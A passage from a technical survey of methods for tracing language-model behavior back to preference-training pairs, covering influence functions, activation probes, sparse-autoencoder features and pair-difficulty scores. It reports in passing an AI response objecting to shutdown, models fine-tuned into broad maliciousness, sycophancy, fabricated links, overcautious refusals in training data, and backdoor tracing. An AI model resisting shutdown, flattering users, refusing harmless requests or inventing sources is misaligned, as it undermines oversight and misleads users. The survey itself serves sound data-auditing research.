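P points closest to the target direction, so it has the highest dot product. The Hessian divides the first coordinate by 4, which cuts P's score to 0.20 and leaves Q's unchanged. R's score becomes nearly zero. If the first entry of the Hessian were 8, R's score would be +0.02, so curvature can change a score's sign as well as its rank.

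Damping weakens this correction. Adding $\lambda$ to both entries of the Hessian gives P a score of $0.8/(4+\lambda)$ and Q a score of $0.6/(1+\lambda)$. The scores are equal at $\lambda = 8$, and above that P ranks higher, as it did with no Hessian. An influence ranking is therefore hard to interpret without the value of $\lambda$.

In the last two rows, Q's gradient has the same direction but is five times as long. This could be because the model has a low margin on Q, which is a real reason for a larger effect, or because of something incidental, such as the length of Q's responses. Either way, the dot product moves Q to the top and the cosine stays the same.

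All these scores use the finished model, where a pair that mattered early may have little weight left. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up the dot products at several checkpoints saved during training, multiplying each by the learning rate at the time:

$$I_{\text{TracIn}} = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla B(\theta_t)^\top \big(-\nabla \ell(z_k,\theta_t)\big).$$

The early checkpoints would cover the period when pair A's weight was still near 0.5. TracIn still omits curvature, so it counts the effect of an early update in full even if later training reversed it. It also assumes plain gradient descent, while most language models are trained with the Adam optimizer, which rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients.

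LESS (Xia et al., 2024), a method for choosing instruction-tuning data, accounts for the Adam optimizer. It first trains the model briefly on a small sample of the data using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. At each saved checkpoint, it computes the step Adam would take on each example, compresses that step, and takes its cosine with the target gradient. The cosine ignores the size of each pair's update. The checkpoints also come from the brief warm-up run, so they may not reflect a pair's effect late in full training.

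### Estimating the curvature

TRAK, DataInf and EK-FAC keep an approximate Hessian, and each simplifies it differently.

TRAK (Park et al., 2023) treats the trained model as if it were linear in its parameters and multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, reducing billions of numbers to a few thousand. The curvature matrix for the reduced gradients is small enough to invert directly. The random reduction adds noise. For good accuracy, TRAK also averages over several models trained on different subsets of the data, which is a serious drawback when each DPO run takes so much compute.

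DataInf, from Kwon and colleagues (2024), approximates the Hessian by an average of simple matrices, one per training example, each built from that example's gradient $v$. Inverting the average is expensive, but each matrix has a known inverse once damping is added. DataInf therefore averages the inverses:

$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(I - \frac{v_i v_i^\top}{\lambda + v_i^\top v_i}\right).$$

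Applying this to a gradient takes only dot products, but the result is approximate because an average of inverses isn't the inverse of an average. For the numbers 1 and 4, the average of the inverses is 0.625 and the inverse of the average is 0.4. The bound on DataInf's error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so the method suits LoRA, which trains relatively few. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju had trained all of their models' parameters, so they used matrix factorization to convert the results into LoRA form before applying DataInf.

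Another problem for preference data is that DataInf builds its curvature from gradients on the actual labels, so a pair contributes in proportion to $\sigma(-m)^2$, compared with $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$ in the Gauss-Newton matrix. For pair C, which has a margin of −2, these factors are 0.78 and 0.10. DataInf will therefore overestimate the curvature in the directions of pairs that the model gets wrong, which probably shrinks the scores of hard and mislabeled pairs.

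EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, is the most elaborate of the three. Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence scores for models with up to 52 billion parameters. It works in four steps:

1. Treat each layer separately, as though a change in one layer had no bearing on the curvature in another.
2. Within a layer, assume that the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. The layer's curvature then factors into two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients.
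3. Find the principal directions of those two matrices, then measure how much actual gradients vary along each combined direction. This is the eigenvalue correction, and it repairs some of the damage from the independence assumption.
4. Add the damping to each of these measured values and divide by the result.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have 280 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 17 million each. Step 3 needs gradients for labels sampled from the model's own predictions. For a DPO pair, this would mean drawing the label at random so that the chosen response wins with probability $\sigma(m)$.

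Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC was about as accurate as the standard iterative method and orders of magnitude faster at the inversion step. They measured accuracy by closeness to the response function that Bae and colleagues defined, and didn't compare the scores with retraining. They also left out the attention layers, which can reduce accuracy. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that on a model with about 1.6 million attention parameters, leaving them out reduced EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523 and its scoring time from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds.

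Using curvature may be less worthwhile in practice than the two-parameter example suggests. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which it gave misaligned responses to about 45% of test prompts on unrelated subjects. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% barely changed the rate. They averaged each result over 12 runs. Across three such datasets, EK-FAC separated high-influence from low-influence examples only slightly better than cosine similarity, which was much faster.

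That is good evidence that a score that takes little compute can sort a dataset into useful groups. However, the data were single responses rather than preference pairs, and every example was bad advice. In a preference dataset where some pairs promote compliance and others promote refusal, the sign of each score matters more, and errors in the curvature estimate could do more harm.

### When the pairs train a reward model

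When developers use a reward model and reinforcement learning, the language model never trains directly on the pairs. A pair's loss has no gradient with respect to the language model's parameters, so analysts compute the pair's influence on the reward model instead.

The formula keeps the same shape. The margin becomes the difference between the two rewards, and the gradients of the rewards replace those of the log-probabilities:

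$$I = \sigma\big(r_l - r_w\big)\;\nabla B^\top H^{-1}\,\big(\nabla r_w - \nabla r_l\big).$$

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) use the reward model's validation loss as $B$ and choose validation pairs to match the behavior they want to trace. For example, to look for labels that favored long responses regardless of quality, they used 2,629 validation pairs in which the chosen response was shorter.

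Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju tried to connect the reward model to changes in the language model. They had found that preference training on Anthropic-HH made several models with up to 7 billion parameters more likely to agree with stereotypes and leak private information. To trace such a change, they formed evaluation pairs from the model's responses before and after training, then estimated how much each training pair had contributed to the reward model's preference between the two responses. They checked the scores against training pairs that looked harmful and found that they mostly matched their intuition, which is much weaker evidence than retraining would be.

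A score of this kind covers only reward model training, not the reinforcement learning that follows. A pair might change the reward for a type of response that the language model never writes, and the change would then have no effect during reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning would amplify even a slight increase in the reward for a type of response that the model can easily produce more often. A reward-model influence score is therefore better used to choose which pairs to investigate than to estimate how much the final behavior would change.

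### Opposite signs

Papers differ in what a positive influence score means. Koh and Liang define influence on the test loss, so a positive score means the example makes the model worse. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same formula with a minus sign, so a positive score means the example makes the model more confident in its prediction. The table converts six definitions to one convention, in which a score is positive when the example raises the behavior measure.

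| Source | Behavior measure | Effect of an example with a positive published score | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | Test loss | Raises it | Keep the sign |
| Min and colleagues | Validation loss | Raises it | Keep the sign |
| Grosse and colleagues | Log-probability of a response | Raises it | Keep the sign |
| Zhang and colleagues | Validation loss | Lowers it | Reverse the sign |
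| Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (contribution score) | Evaluation loss | Lowers it | Reverse the sign |
| *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* | Loss on the model's prediction | Lowers it | Reverse the sign |

The terminology can also be confusing, since Min and colleagues call a pair "positively-contributing" when its score is negative, meaning that the pair lowers the loss. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju divide each contribution score by the largest absolute score in the dataset before averaging. A single extreme pair can then pull the average toward zero, so one shouldn't compare these averages between models.

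A simple way to catch a sign error in code is to use a training pair's own loss as the behavior measure and compute the pair's influence on it. Training on a pair should lower its own loss, so under the convention above the result must be negative. If it is positive, the code uses the opposite convention or has a bug.

### What gradient scoring costs

The order of the calculation greatly affects how much computation it takes. The product $\nabla B^\top H^{-1}$ requires a lot of computation but is the same for every pair, so one computes it once per behavior measure and then takes its dot product with each pair's gradient. Most of the remaining computation goes into the pairs' gradients.

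Zhang and colleagues timed the simplest version, with no Hessian, on a single H100 GPU. For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, computing the gradients of 3,000 validation pairs took 3 hours 56 minutes, and scoring 5,000 training pairs took another 6 hours 3 minutes, or about 4.4 seconds per pair. (Their table labels the rates as pairs per second, but the run times show that they are seconds per pair.) At that rate, scoring the 258,622 Dolci pairs would take about 310 hours and cost about $600 at $2 an hour, a tiny fraction of the cost of leave-one-out retraining.

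Much of that time was probably avoidable. On the same GPU, the model processed 33 pairs a second when it only computed their probabilities, and computing a gradient usually takes about three times as long. The extra time may have come from processing pairs one at a time and working with vectors of a billion numbers.

Min and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with LoRA, so each gradient had 42 million numbers and took up 160 MB. Storing 100,000 of them would have required 15.6 TB. Without that much storage, DataInf has to compute every gradient at least twice, because it needs dot products among the training gradients. Min and colleagues instead compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, or 256 KB, which reduced the total to 24.4 GB.

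The compression shuffles a gradient's entries, multiplies each by a random +1 or −1, and adds them up in bins of about 640. The same shuffle and the same signs apply to every gradient. To see why dot products survive, take a bin with just two entries. For gradients $a$ and $b$ with random signs $s_1$ and $s_2$, the product of the two sums is

$$(s_1a_1+s_2a_2)(s_1b_1+s_2b_2) = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + s_1s_2\,(a_1b_2+a_2b_1).$$

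The first two terms are the original dot product, and the last is equally likely to be added or subtracted, so it averages to zero. In the sycophancy experiments, scores from compressed gradients had a 0.93 correlation with DataInf scores.

For 100,000 pairs, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation took 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression. With compression, the total is about 0.4 seconds per pair, less than a tenth of Zhang and colleagues' figure, on a model eight times as large. An analyst who saves the compressed gradients can test a new behavior measure in minutes, because only that measure's gradient has to be computed. But the saved gradients are valid for only one checkpoint, so a method like TracIn has to compute and compress them again for each checkpoint it includes.

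Scoring only the pairs that share words with the test prompts would reduce computation further, but Grosse and colleagues, who tried this kind of filter on pretraining data, warn that it can hide the most interesting results. They looked for the training texts that most influenced a response in which an AI objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts shared phrases with the response but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top texts shared few words with the response but were related by theme, such as a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. A word filter built around dangerous requests would probably discard a pair about a mocking poem before any gradient method could score it.

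## Scoring pairs with the model's activations

Goodfire found the poem pair using the model's activations instead of gradients. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes for every token in a text, and passages with similar meaning or style tend to have similar activations. Goodfire used them to describe how OLMo 2's responses had changed during DPO, then searched for preference pairs whose two responses differed in the same way. The poem pair ranked fourth out of about 378,000.

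### Building the probe

The description of the change is a probe, a direction in the model's activations that represents a behavior. To build it, Goodfire needed prompts that the model had refused before DPO and answered afterward. They had xAI's Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and attached one to three formatting instructions to each. The models from before and after DPO each responded to every request 100 times with the instructions and 100 times without them, and GPT-5-mini scored the responses for toxicity. Goodfire kept only the 150 prompts for which the later model's responses scored above zero with the instructions and the other three sets of responses all scored zero.

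From there the method has three steps:

1. Take the two models' responses to each of the 150 prompts and run both through the earlier model. Average its layer-20 activations over each response, subtract the earlier model's response from the later model's, and average the 150 differences. The result is the probe, $v$.
2. Run the chosen and rejected responses of each preference pair through the earlier model too, average the activations in the same way, and subtract rejected from chosen. Call this difference $d_k$ for pair $k$.
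3. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between $d_k$ and $v$.

Writing $a(x,y)$ for the averaged activations of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the score is

$$s_k = \frac{v \cdot d_k}{|v|\,|d_k|}, \qquad d_k = a(x_k,y_w) - a(x_k,y_l).$$

Because every response goes through the same earlier model, $v$ describes a difference between texts and contains no direct information about how DPO changed the parameters. Swapping a pair's labels reverses $d_k$, which changes only the sign of the score.

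The scores ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. In the highest-ranked pairs, someone makes a harmful or explicit request, often with detailed instructions about tone and format, and the chosen response complies while the rejected one refuses. The lowest-ranked pairs have the opposite pattern.

This ranking doesn't depend on a pair's difficulty. The score doesn't include the margin, and every margin is zero under the earlier model because that model is also the reference model.

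Before ranking any pairs, Goodfire checked that the direction was related to the behavior. They added a multiple of $v$ to the earlier model's activations as it wrote, a technique called steering. The steered model complied with many more harmful requests that had a formatting instruction attached, but with hardly any more of those without one. The probe had evidently captured something more specific than a general willingness to comply.

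### Retraining without the flagged pairs

To measure the effect of changing the data, Goodfire took 120 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, each combining a harmful request with a formatting instruction. They sampled 100 responses per prompt and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each response was harmful. For example, the DPO-trained model never complied when asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied 95% of the time when the request included a 50-word limit.

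They then changed the dataset in several ways and repeated DPO from the same fine-tuned model each time. For comparison, they also retrained on the original data and on data with random pairs removed.

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels of the top 30,000 pairs | 78% | The same, and a small drop on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics |
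| Remove every pair involving any of four source models | 84% | No significant change on GSM8K |

The reductions are relative to a model retrained on the original data. If that model's harmful response rate were 30%, for instance, a 63% reduction would bring it to about 11%.

The evaluation prompts came from real users and the probe's prompts from Grok 4, so the result doesn't depend on reusing the same requests. But the test isn't completely independent, because Goodfire chose layer 20 based on steering experiments that used the same 120 evaluation prompts. This probably didn't inflate the results much, since there were only eleven layers to choose from. The trends were similar when they attached two varied instructions to each prompt, though they tried this on only ten prompts.

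Refusals of harmless requests increase slightly because the ranking mostly separates pairs that reward compliance from pairs that reward refusal, so removing the top-ranked pairs leaves a dataset that favors refusal more than before. Some of the refusals left in the dataset are overcautious, such as the one that declines to criticize a children's television show.

Goodfire suggests that the success of swapping labels points to systematic mislabeling. The contents of the top-ranked pairs are some evidence for this, at least by a standard that includes harmlessness. Swapping labels also reduced the behavior more than removing the pairs did, but that isn't evidence of mislabeling. Swapping a pair's labels changes a training step more than removing the pair does, so it should reduce the behavior more whether or not the original labels were right.

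Goodfire achieved the 84% reduction with a much blunter change, dropping every pair in which either response came from one of four language models. Of the 20 models behind the dataset's responses, these four had the highest rates of chosen responses appearing among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. If all 20 had contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the data, or 140,000 pairs, nearly five times as many as in the other two experiments.

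Goodfire repeated this with four ranking methods, and each gave a different set of four models. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compares a pair with each of the 150 differences separately and keeps the highest similarity. Because the set depended on the ranking method, the result is better evidence that the problem was concentrated in some sources than that these particular four models caused it.

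### Comparison with a gradient method and a judge

Goodfire also ranked the same pairs using LESS, the gradient method, and an LLM judge. For LESS, the validation pairs were a harmful and a harmless response to each of the 150 probe prompts. The judge, GPT-5-mini, scored both responses in every training pair for toxicity, and Goodfire ranked the pairs by the gap between the two scores. Asking the judge to consider instruction-following as well made no significant difference.

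At 30,000 pairs, the probe gave the largest reduction for both removal and swapping. When Goodfire removed only 3,000 pairs, the smallest number they tried, the judge and LESS both did better. The probe's advantage therefore comes from pairs further down the list, and these results give someone who can inspect or remove only a few thousand pairs no reason to prefer it. The judge did worse than the probe at 30,000 even though the same model also classified responses as harmful in the evaluation.

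LESS is only one gradient method, and it omits curvature, so this isn't a general defeat for gradients.

| Method | Cost of scoring all pairs | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | $30 (12 H100-hours) | 0.11 seconds |
| LESS | $320 (128 H100-hours) | 1.2 seconds |
| LLM judge | $500 in API fees | – |

These figures exclude the search for the 150 prompts, which required toxicity scores for 3.2 million responses. The judge scored about 756,000 responses for $500, so at the same rate the scores for the search would have cost about $2,100. Fewer samples would surely be enough to find 150 suitable prompts, and LESS used the same probe prompts. But for a single behavior that is easy to describe in words, the judge may be the cheapest of the three methods overall.

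The difference in time between the probe and gradients also depends on the implementation. Min and colleagues' compressed gradients took about 0.4 seconds per pair on a model of similar size, which is closer to the probe's time than to LESS's.

### How a probe score relates to influence

Comparing activations may seem unrelated to the influence function, but one can get from the influence function to a probe score by simplifying it several times. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, set out the steps. They begin with the full formula and change the behavior measure. Instead of the loss on particular test responses, they use the strength of a concept in the model's activations on a test text, $B = v \cdot a_{\text{test}}$. In the sign convention used here, the influence of training example $k$ is then

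$$I_k = -\nabla (v\cdot a_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_k).$$

(Their version omits the minus sign.)

The reason for the change is that much of a test response is unrelated to the behavior. In one of the paper's examples, a model fine-tuned to be malicious answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The most influential groups of training examples concerned subjects such as legal terms and tax relief when the target was the response itself, but criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression when the target was a direction for "evil".

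To simplify the formula, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of the concept's strength is $J_{\text{test}}^\top v$ and the gradient of the training loss is $J_{\text{train}}^\top \nabla_a \ell$. Dropping the Hessian gives

$$I_k \approx -\,v^\top \big(J_{\text{test}}J_{\text{train}}^\top\big)\,\nabla_a \ell.$$

The matrix in brackets determines how a training step that shifts the activations on the training example also shifts them on the test text. Computing it requires gradients, so the next simplification replaces it with the identity matrix. What remains is $-v^\top\nabla_a\ell$, which measures whether the activations would have to move along $v$ for the training response to become more likely. Kowal and colleagues approximate that movement by the difference between the training response $y$ and the response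 $y'$ that the model would write itself:

$$I_k \approx v\cdot\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big].$$

This is the "projection difference" from earlier work on directions for personality traits. Replacing $y'$ with the rejected response and dividing by the lengths of the vectors gives Goodfire's score. The derivation assumes supervised fine-tuning, so it supports using the score on preference pairs only by analogy.

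An even simpler version, the "vector filter", drops $y'$ and scores each example as $v\cdot a(x,y)$. It can give high scores to examples that would teach the model nothing because the model already writes such responses.

| Method | Seconds to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The times for the first two don't include estimating and inverting the Hessian. The projection difference is slower than the vector filter mainly because the model has to write its own responses, which is unnecessary with preference pairs.

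To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets in which half the responses were harmless and half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. Training on such material can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, and trained again.

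For the "evil" trait in Qwen, Concept Influence separated the harmful examples best on all four datasets. For sycophancy in the same model, the projection difference did best on two of them. Training on only the most influential examples in the insecure code dataset produced an "evil" score of about 10 out of 100, compared with about 1 for training on the whole dataset.

They also ranked the conversations in OASST1, an ordinary dataset written by volunteers. Training on all of its English conversations raised Qwen2-7B's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The simplest method gave the best result, though the differences in "evil" are small on a scale of 100.

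### Resemblance and causation

A high probe score means that the difference between a pair's responses resembles the change in the model's behavior. It doesn't show that training on the pair contributed to that change, which depends largely on what the simplifications removed. Replacing $J_{\text{test}}J_{\text{train}}^\top$ with the identity matrix assumes that a shift in activations on one prompt carries over equally to every other prompt. For the poem pair, this would mean that learning to mock a public figure's looks transfers fully to spreading lies about a competitor. There may be some transfer, but the probe score doesn't measure it.

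Data can also cause a behavior without resembling it. The dataset of mathematical mistakes made Qwen more malicious, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. Kowal and colleagues recommend gradient methods when the training data and the behavior belong to different domains. Preference pairs have a similar problem. *Unintentional Unalignment* showed that training on refusals can make a model less safe when a pair's two responses are too similar. If both are refusals, the difference between them may have almost nothing to do with compliance, so the probe would rank the pair somewhere in the middle.

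The probe can also capture more than the intended behavior, since $v$ includes anything that consistently differs between the two models' responses to the 150 prompts. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Anatomy of Post-Training* when they tried to stop a model from learning particular kinds of formatting, such as bold text or emoji. When they trained a probe for one kind and removed the tokens it flagged, the other kinds became rarer too, apparently because the probe was detecting heavy formatting in general.

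Steering shows that a direction can produce the behavior, but not which pairs moved the model in that direction. Retraining gives much stronger evidence, though only about the pairs as a group. Goodfire's experiment shows that the top 30,000 pairs together helped cause the harmful responses. Thousands of them, possibly including the poem pair, may have contributed nothing. The method's success also depends on the behavior. Ranking pairs with a probe did almost nothing to reduce sycophancy in Olmo 3.

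*Where Did It Go Wrong?* proposes a compromise between the two approaches. It uses both a model's activations and their gradients to trace harmful content and planted backdoors back to the training data.

### When nobody knows what to look for

A probe requires a known behavior and examples of responses that do and don't show it. Gradient methods often use such examples too, as LESS did here, but they can instead use a general measure such as validation loss, which doesn't require choosing a behavior. Goodfire's probe method also needed the model from just before DPO, which Ai2 had released.

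Goodfire also tried the method without starting from a known behavior. They compared random user prompts with random training pairs and grouped those with similar activation differences. Two of the groups contained harmful requests that the model had begun to fulfill during DPO. In one, the matching training pairs rewarded compliance, but in the other they rewarded refusal, the opposite of what the model had learned. Goodfire doesn't claim that this approach would have revealed the effect of formatting instructions.

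A more systematic approach is to describe the whole dataset in terms of recognizable features and check which ones are associated with preferred responses. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct the model's activations using only a few features at a time from a larger set. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as refusing a request or using emoji.

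Movva and colleagues used this tool in their LMArena analysis, which found that voters disliked refusals. They converted each response to a list of numbers with a separate text-embedding model, then trained an autoencoder on the differences between the two lists in each pair. The autoencoder had 32 features, of which about four were active for any one pair. A language model described each feature after reading five pairs in which that feature was strong. Finally, they used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

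The features achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices. Some of the people had written down their reasons. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, those reasons matched at least one active feature in 60% of pairs, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

An accurate feature can be misleading. In one dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although most annotators were politically centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A model trained on these pairs might still learn to avoid the subject where it is relevant.

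*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead has a language model propose principles, in ordinary sentences, that would explain the choices in preference data. Movva and colleagues report that their own method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, and that Inverse Constitutional AI missed the dislike of refusals on LMArena.

None of these descriptions shows what a model will learn from the data. Bhalla and colleagues tested that directly, using features from the activations of the model they were about to train, a version of Llama-3.1-8B. They grouped the Dolci pairs by the subjects in either response, ignoring the labels. Within each group, they measured whether a set of related features appeared more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones, then compared the result with the rest of the dataset to remove general effects, such as chosen responses being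 longer. After DPO, they checked how the same features had changed in the model's own responses.

The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in those changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). A more detailed version that predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt reached an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of these kinds each made up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs. The $R^2$ of 0.9 is high, but it comes from responses to Dolci's own prompts and concerns groups of features rather than the effects of individual pairs.

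Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, connect features to individual examples. They fitted a linear model that predicts refusals in a small Llama model from 75 features, then measured how one gradient step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples changed the linear model's coefficients. However, the linear model is a crude summary. It correctly predicted whether the Llama model would refuse on 67.3% of harmful prompts, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome.

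Some of the pairs that Bhalla and colleagues found in Dolci rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, which were often framed as fiction, according to Goodfire's summary of the work. Others rewarded flattering responses to nonsensical physics questions, or links to resources on sensitive topics. The trained model learned to produce such links, and nearly all of them were made up.

DPO made all four tested models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, more willing to comply with harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones. Some of the harmful compliance may therefore come from a general shift away from refusing, and harmless preference pairs could have contributed to that shift.

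Bhalla and colleagues had more consistent success with reward shaping than with removing pairs. Reward shaping keeps the pairs and adjusts the reward in the DPO loss according to how strongly a response shows a concept. A large enough adjustment can make a model refuse more harmful requests than it did before DPO, while removing pairs can only prevent the model from learning what it would have learned from them.

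Bhalla and colleagues also tried to prevent four narrower behaviors, but even with the best method, only the invented links became rarer by a statistically significant amount. Another of the four was writing a certain kind of objectionable fan fiction. They deleted the pairs that matched its typical wording, but DPO still made the model more inclined to write it. The data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage before DPO, contained a much larger set of similar examples. They suspect that the model had already picked up the behavior there, and that other pairs, perhaps ones rewarding fan fiction in general, then strengthened it.

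## Measuring the difficulty of a preference pair

A difficulty score ranks preference pairs by how hard they are to learn. Unlike an influence score or a probe score, it doesn't require an analyst to choose a behavior first, and it usually takes much less computation than gradients do. Developers therefore often use difficulty to decide which pairs to keep. But researchers measure it in at least six ways, and a pair that is hard by one measure can be easy by another.

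| Score | What it requires | Value for a hard pair | Changes with the language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned step | The pair's margin after every training step | High | Yes |
| Held-out loss | Several training runs on parts of the data | High | Yes |
| Implicit reward margin | Four log-probabilities, from a trained model and its reference model | Low | Yes |
| External reward gap | A separate reward model | Low | No |
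| Rating gap | Ratings from an LLM judge | Low | No |
| Prompt difficulty | Sampled responses and a reward model | Low mean reward | Yes |

### Scores from a language model

The learned step is the closest to the everyday meaning of difficulty. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define it as the earliest training step after which the pair's margin stays above a threshold $\delta$:

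$$\text{LS} = \min\{\,t_0 : m_t > \delta \ \text{ for all } t > t_0\,\}.$$

They set $\delta$ to 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% probability that the chosen response is better. A temporary rise above 0.4 doesn't count. If a pair's margin never settles above the threshold, its learned step is recorded as the last step of training, so this measure can't rank such pairs against each other.

Gao and colleagues computed the learned step only for pairs held out of training. If the model trained on a pair at step 500, the pair's margin would probably jump at that point, and the score would partly reflect the order of the training data. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since their runs lasted up to 948 steps and scoring 60,000 pairs at every step would require up to about 57 million margins per run.

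As a substitute that needs less computation, they split the dataset in half at random, train a model on each half with DPO, and compute each pair's loss under the model that didn't train on it. They do this three times with different splits and average each pair's three losses. They call the result validation loss, but "held-out loss" is clearer because validation loss usually means an average over many pairs. The six half-sized runs take as much computation as three full ones. On Dolci, that would cost about $630 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

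For a single model, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, so ranking pairs by loss reverses their ranking by implicit reward margin. Studies differ in which model supplies the margin. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 random pairs and used its margins to score the whole dataset. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, instead used a published model that had already been through preference training, along with its earlier checkpoint. On a dataset of 77,000 pairs, scoring every pair, selecting 10% and training on those took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes to train on all the data. Most of the 83 minutes must have gone into scoring. One risk of using a published model is that its developers may have trained it on some of the same pairs.

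Studies also disagree about how to treat negative margins. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed margin, so the pairs they count as hardest are those where the scoring model most strongly favors the rejected response. They justify this by saying that the gradient's weight $\sigma(-m)$ is largest when the margin is zero, which is true only if no margin is negative, because the weight keeps rising below zero. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, use the absolute value instead, so the invented pairs A and C, with margins of 2 and −2, are equally easy.

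Huang and colleagues wanted a score they could compute before training, when every DPO margin is zero. They dropped the reference model and compared the average log-probability per token of the two responses. This measures which response the model is already more likely to write, so a fluent wrong answer can score better than an awkward correct one.

### Scores from a judge

The external reward gap is a separate reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a small gap means that judges would be nearly evenly split, so *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) treats the gap as a measure of uncertainty. This interpretation holds only if the reward model's scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale and its training data resembled the pairs in question.

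The rating gap is the same subtraction using an LLM judge's ratings. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, note that it takes no extra computation, because datasets like UltraFeedback already include the ratings. They found that about half of UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs differ by less than 1 point, and 7,387 by less than 0.5. Developers still filter on this gap. For the helpfulness data described in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge rated responses from 1 to 10, and the developers kept a pair only if the gap was at least 2 and the better response scored above 6.

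If the ratings also determined the labels, the gap can never be negative, so a pair the judge got wrong looks like any other, and a confident mistake looks like an easy pair. A different judge might catch the mistake, but then the difficulty depends on the choice of judge. Deng and colleagues found that pairs selected for a large gap under one reward model could have almost no gap under another, even though the two models performed similarly on a standard benchmark.

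### The difficulty of the prompt

Two responses to a very hard question can be easy to tell apart if one is nonsense. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, therefore measure the prompt's difficulty separately from the pair's. They have the language model write ten responses, score each with a reward model, and take the average. A low average means the model usually answers the prompt badly.

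They chose ten samples because the distribution of averages looked almost the same with twenty. They also cite a statistical test with a p-value below 0.05, but that would normally be evidence that the two distributions differ. Neither comparison shows whether individual prompts keep the same rank.

A more basic problem is that adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves a reward model's training loss unchanged, so the loss does not make average scores comparable across prompts. Two reward models with different training data and loss functions produced similar difficulty estimates, which is somewhat reassuring.

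*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure, called prompt complexity. The researchers sample ten responses to a prompt, compute how predictable each one is to a fixed language model, and take the standard deviation. On 500 prompts, this measure had a correlation of 0.68 with people's ratings of complexity. Its correlation with the judge's rating gap was only 0.12 on UltraFeedback and 0.08 on OpenAssistant. A prompt's complexity is therefore a very weak predictor of whether its two responses are close in quality.

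### How stable the rankings are

Measuring a pair's difficulty is of little use if it changes from run to run. To test whether it does, Gao and colleagues set aside 300 UltraFeedback pairs and trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, ten times each, on different subsets of the remaining data. They recorded the step at which each model learned each of the 300 pairs, and the order was similar across all 40 runs. The rank correlation between a pair's average learned step and its average held-out loss was between 0.92 and 0.93 for each of the four models.

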